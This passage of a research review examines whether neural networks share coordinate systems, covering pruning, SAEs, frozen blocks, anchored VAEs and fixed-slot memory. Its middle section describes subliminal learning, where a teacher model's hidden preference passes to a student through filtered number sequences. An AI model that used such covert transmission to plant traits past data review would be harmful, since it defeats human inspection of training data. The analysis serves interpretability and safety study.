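Pruning, which sets some of a model's weights to zero, also produces descendants. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) applied public SAEs for the original Gemma 3 1B to versions with half their weights removed. Pruning with Wanda, a method that selects weights using both their values and the model's activations, reduced EV from 0.989 to 0.976. Removing the smallest weights reduced it to 0.923 and lowered the average number of active features from 11.4 to 4.5. On Gemma 2 2B, removing the smallest half of the weights reduced EV from 0.733 to 0.467. The high scores for Gemma 3 may overstate how well individual features survived,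 because an SAE that explains 99% of the variance with 11 features is probably describing a few dominant directions.

Some research methods depend on fine-tuned models keeping their parent's coordinate system. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) applies the parent's SAEs to four fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B and treats any change in their features as a real change in the representation. *SAE on activation differences* trains an SAE on the difference between a chat model's activations and its base model's. Doing this with runs A and B would give a difference of (−2, 2) for input 1, even though both runs represent it equally well. A rotation during fine-tuning would therefore look like new content.

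### Preferences hidden in numbers

Subliminal learning, which Cloud and colleagues reported in 2025, seems to depend partly on the models having a common origin. In their main experiment, they told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed any reference to owls and fine-tuned a student model on the numbers. The student also began to name owls as its favourite animal when it had the same base model as the teacher, but generally not when the base models differed.

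*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation, which we can derive for one small step. Let θ be the shared starting weights and θ + δ the teacher's weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jδ, where J holds the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A gradient step that reduces the squared difference moves the student by ηJᵀJδ, where η is the step size. The dot product of this move with δ is η‖Jδ‖², which can't be negative. So the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the inputs have nothing to do with owls. A student with other starting weights has different derivatives, so its step may not bring it closer to the teacher.

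This argument concerns the whole set of weights and doesn't show that a specific preference, such as one for owls, will transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that instructing Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to love an animal acted much like adding one steering vector to their activations. Fine-tuning on the numbers gave the student a similar vector. Undoing the student's shift along that vector removed more than half of the acquired preference.

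Adding the vector makes the model talk about the animal and slightly changes which numbers it writes. The effect on numbers depends on that model's later layers. A student with the same weights can reproduce the altered numbers by learning the same vector, which also gives it the preference for the animal. In an unrelated model, a vector that produces those numbers might mean something else. Consistent with this, steering a model with its own vector usually helped it predict numbers written by a copy of itself under the same instruction. Steering OLMo with vectors from OLMo 3 made it worse at predicting numbers written by Qwen, but better at predicting numbers written by a relative of the same OLMo model.

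However, shared starting weights aren't strictly necessary. Tang and colleagues trained many students on numbers generated by small Pythia and OLMo models. They counted the students that preferred the teacher's animal more strongly than every control student did, and measured the median rise in that animal's probability among the students they counted. "Same data" means the same order of training data for Pythia and the same collection of texts for OLMo.

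| Teacher and student share | Pythia: above all controls | Pythia: median rise | OLMo: above all controls | OLMo: median rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 97% | 35.3 points | 86% | 9.6 points |
| Starting weights only | 47% | 6.0 points | 37% | 2.1 points |
| Same data only | 16% | 1.9 points | 48% | 3.4 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points | 37% | 2.5 points |

Even when teacher and student share neither, far more students beat the controls than chance would produce, though the typical effect is small. Sharing starting weights helped noticeably in Pythia, even though the teacher and student had each gone through a full training run since then, but it didn't help in OLMo. These results contradict the claim in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) that teacher and student must share their starting weights.

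The gap between related and unrelated models is also large at a greater scale. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million sequences of numbers from a Qwen model told to love cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers and the Llama student in a few percent, up from none in 1,000 answers before training. Each setting had only one seed.

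Subliminal learning is an imperfect test of shared coordinates because it can fail between identical models and succeed for simple reasons. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Nief, Fu and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen student on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves. The student named wolves 50% of the time under the system prompt used in training, but only 13% of the time with an empty prompt, compared with 9% before training. The effect disappeared when they updated all the weights instead of using LoRA, although Tang and colleagues did find it in Pythia with all the weights updated. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found almost no effect in one of the models it tested, even though the student and teacher were the same model.

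Some of the signal is also simply how often each number appears. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the frequencies the teacher had used. These still produced 40% to 92% of the original effect in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

### Freezing the first blocks

Two networks can share a coordinate system without sharing all their starting weights. Brown and colleagues trained an image classifier, copied its first few blocks into a new network and froze them. They then trained the remaining blocks from new random weights. Freezing only two blocks significantly increased the correlation between matched neurons in the two networks' later layers. It also made stitching without a map work much better, both for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and for a vision transformer on ImageNet.

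The stitch worked without a map, which is good evidence that the two networks share coordinates. But the networks aren't independent, because the later layers in both receive exactly the same early features. They therefore probably compute more similar things, and use more similar coordinates, than independent networks would.

The residual stream is the obvious explanation for the agreement, because the frozen blocks write to it in fixed directions that later blocks have to read. Brown and colleagues tested this on ResNet-20, which normally applies a nonlinearity to the stream after each block. Removing the nonlinearity made the stream purely additive, like a transformer's, but made little difference to the agreement. This suggests that a purely additive stream isn't the cause, though later blocks must adapt to the frozen features with or without the nonlinearity.

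Sharing only the input and output weights may not be enough. McCann's small transformers shared both, yet unchanged SAEs still failed at every site in between. The input weights fix the directions of the token and position vectors, but each run can write the features it computes later in new directions. Frozen blocks also fix the directions of the first computed features. The two studies used different architectures and measurements, so the comparison is only suggestive.

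Freezing takes little compute, and Brown and colleagues recommend it for interpretability research and for training networks in separate parts. But every new network has the first one's early features, including any flaws. Researchers can't use the method to test whether networks independently learn the same features, because it builds in some of the agreement.

### Saved reference points

Martinez and Pearson (2022), in *Reproducible, incremental representation learning with Rosetta VAE*, fix the codes for a few examples instead of freezing weights. Their method applies to variational autoencoders (VAEs), whose encoders produce a range of possible codes for each input. They train one VAE, group its codes into clusters, and save the real example nearest the centre of each cluster together with its code. A new VAE then trains with its usual objective plus a penalty:

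ρ Σ (‖x − m(z)‖² + ‖z − μ(x)‖²).

Here x is a saved example, z is its saved code, μ is the new encoder's average code and m is the new decoder. The penalty trains the encoder to map each saved example to its saved code and the decoder to rebuild the example from that code. The number ρ sets how strongly the new network must follow the old one.

In the four-input example, saving only input 1 would not determine the direction of feature two. Saving inputs 1 and 3 would determine it and penalise both the rotation in run B and the stretch in run C. The method can therefore correct differences that cosines to anchors would not detect, but only while a network is training.

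Martinez and Pearson retrained each type of model ten times, using 64 saved points for handwritten digits and 64 for recordings of birdsong. The codes varied much less between runs than those of ordinary VAEs, even when the ordinary VAEs all used the same seed. Small unpredictable differences in how graphics processors do arithmetic made those same-seed runs diverge.

The method had mixed results when points were saved from one half of a dataset and a new model was trained on the other half, with the aim of matching the codes of a model trained on all the data. It did well on digits, but on the second half of the birdsong data, a more strongly regularised VAE came closer to those codes. The main measure allowed any linear map between the two sets of codes, so it gives little evidence about whether the coordinates themselves agreed. The codes also have few dimensions, and a residual stream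 with thousands would probably need many more saved points.

### Coordinates chosen before training

In *The Coordinate System Problem in Persistent Structural Memory for Neural Architectures*, Basu (2026) tried to preserve what a network had learned while resetting all its weights. The network assigns each token in a sequence partly to each of 32 learned slots. A separate table scores how useful each route from one slot to another has been, and the scores rise after correct predictions and fall after wrong ones. Basu trained the network on artificial sequences, reset its weights, kept the table and trained it on a new task. Some new tasks had the same hidden patterns as the old one but used different tokens.

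Starting with the table instead of an empty one did not help, and changed the average accuracy during training by between −0.004 and +0.001, from a base of about 0.70. Basu attributes this to the reset network learning new slots, so an entry for the route from slot 7 to slot 23 no longer refers to the same thing.

Matching the slots afterwards didn't solve the problem. Basu trained two networks on tasks with the same patterns but different tokens, then searched for the one-to-one matching that made their slots agree best. The correlation was 3.5%, compared with 3.1% (1/32) by chance. This is weaker evidence of unrelated coordinates than it appears, because Basu notes that each token is spread over all the slots. When the spread is nearly even, every slot overlaps with every other by about 1/32, so no matching can do much better than another, whatever the two networks have learned. Basu also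 didn't try rotating or mixing the slots, only reordering them.

The next version replaced the learned slots with fixed ones, computed from cosines of random numbers that depended only on the token's position (random Fourier features). Position 5 therefore had the same slots in every network. With three seeds, the saved table seemed to raise accuracy by 0.003 on one related task. With ten seeds, the average effects on the four tasks were −0.001 or −0.002, and none was significant.

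Basu concludes that stable coordinates are necessary but not sufficient. The experiment is better evidence that they are insufficient than that they are necessary, because no version with stable coordinates had yet worked. Using the table to adjust learning rates instead of routes gave an average gain of 0.002 over seven seeds, which wasn't significant either. Slots based only on position are stable because they ignore the content of the sequence, so they carry little information about which patterns it contains. For practical use, Basu recommends a frozen pretrained encoder, which would be both stable and informative, but it would then be unclear whether any benefit came from the memory or from the encoder's earlier training.

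The first reported success used a small network that learned to fill in missing parts of patterns described in the fixed coordinates. Basu compared it with a random version of the same network, since any extra signal might help by regularising training. The table shows the gains in average accuracy over training without either network.

| New task | Trained network | Random network | Trained minus random | Difference Basu reports |
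|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same patterns, first task | 0.007 | 0.005 | 0.002 | 0.013 |
| Same patterns, second task | 0.016 | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Other patterns, first task | 0.015 | 0.016 | −0.001 | −0.002 |
| Other patterns, second task | 0.016 | 0.009 | 0.007 | 0.000 |

Basu puts the benefit specific to tasks with the same patterns at about 0.006. But subtracting the published averages gives a mean benefit of 0.003 both for those tasks and for the others, which leaves no specific benefit. The discrepancy might arise from a comparison limited to matching seeds, since the trained network had ten seeds and the random one only five. Even a true gain of 0.006 would be about the size of the variation between seeds in Basu's earlier experiments. These results come from one author, small networks and artificial tasks, and are too little evidence to conclude that fixing coordinates in advance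 makes learned structure transferable.
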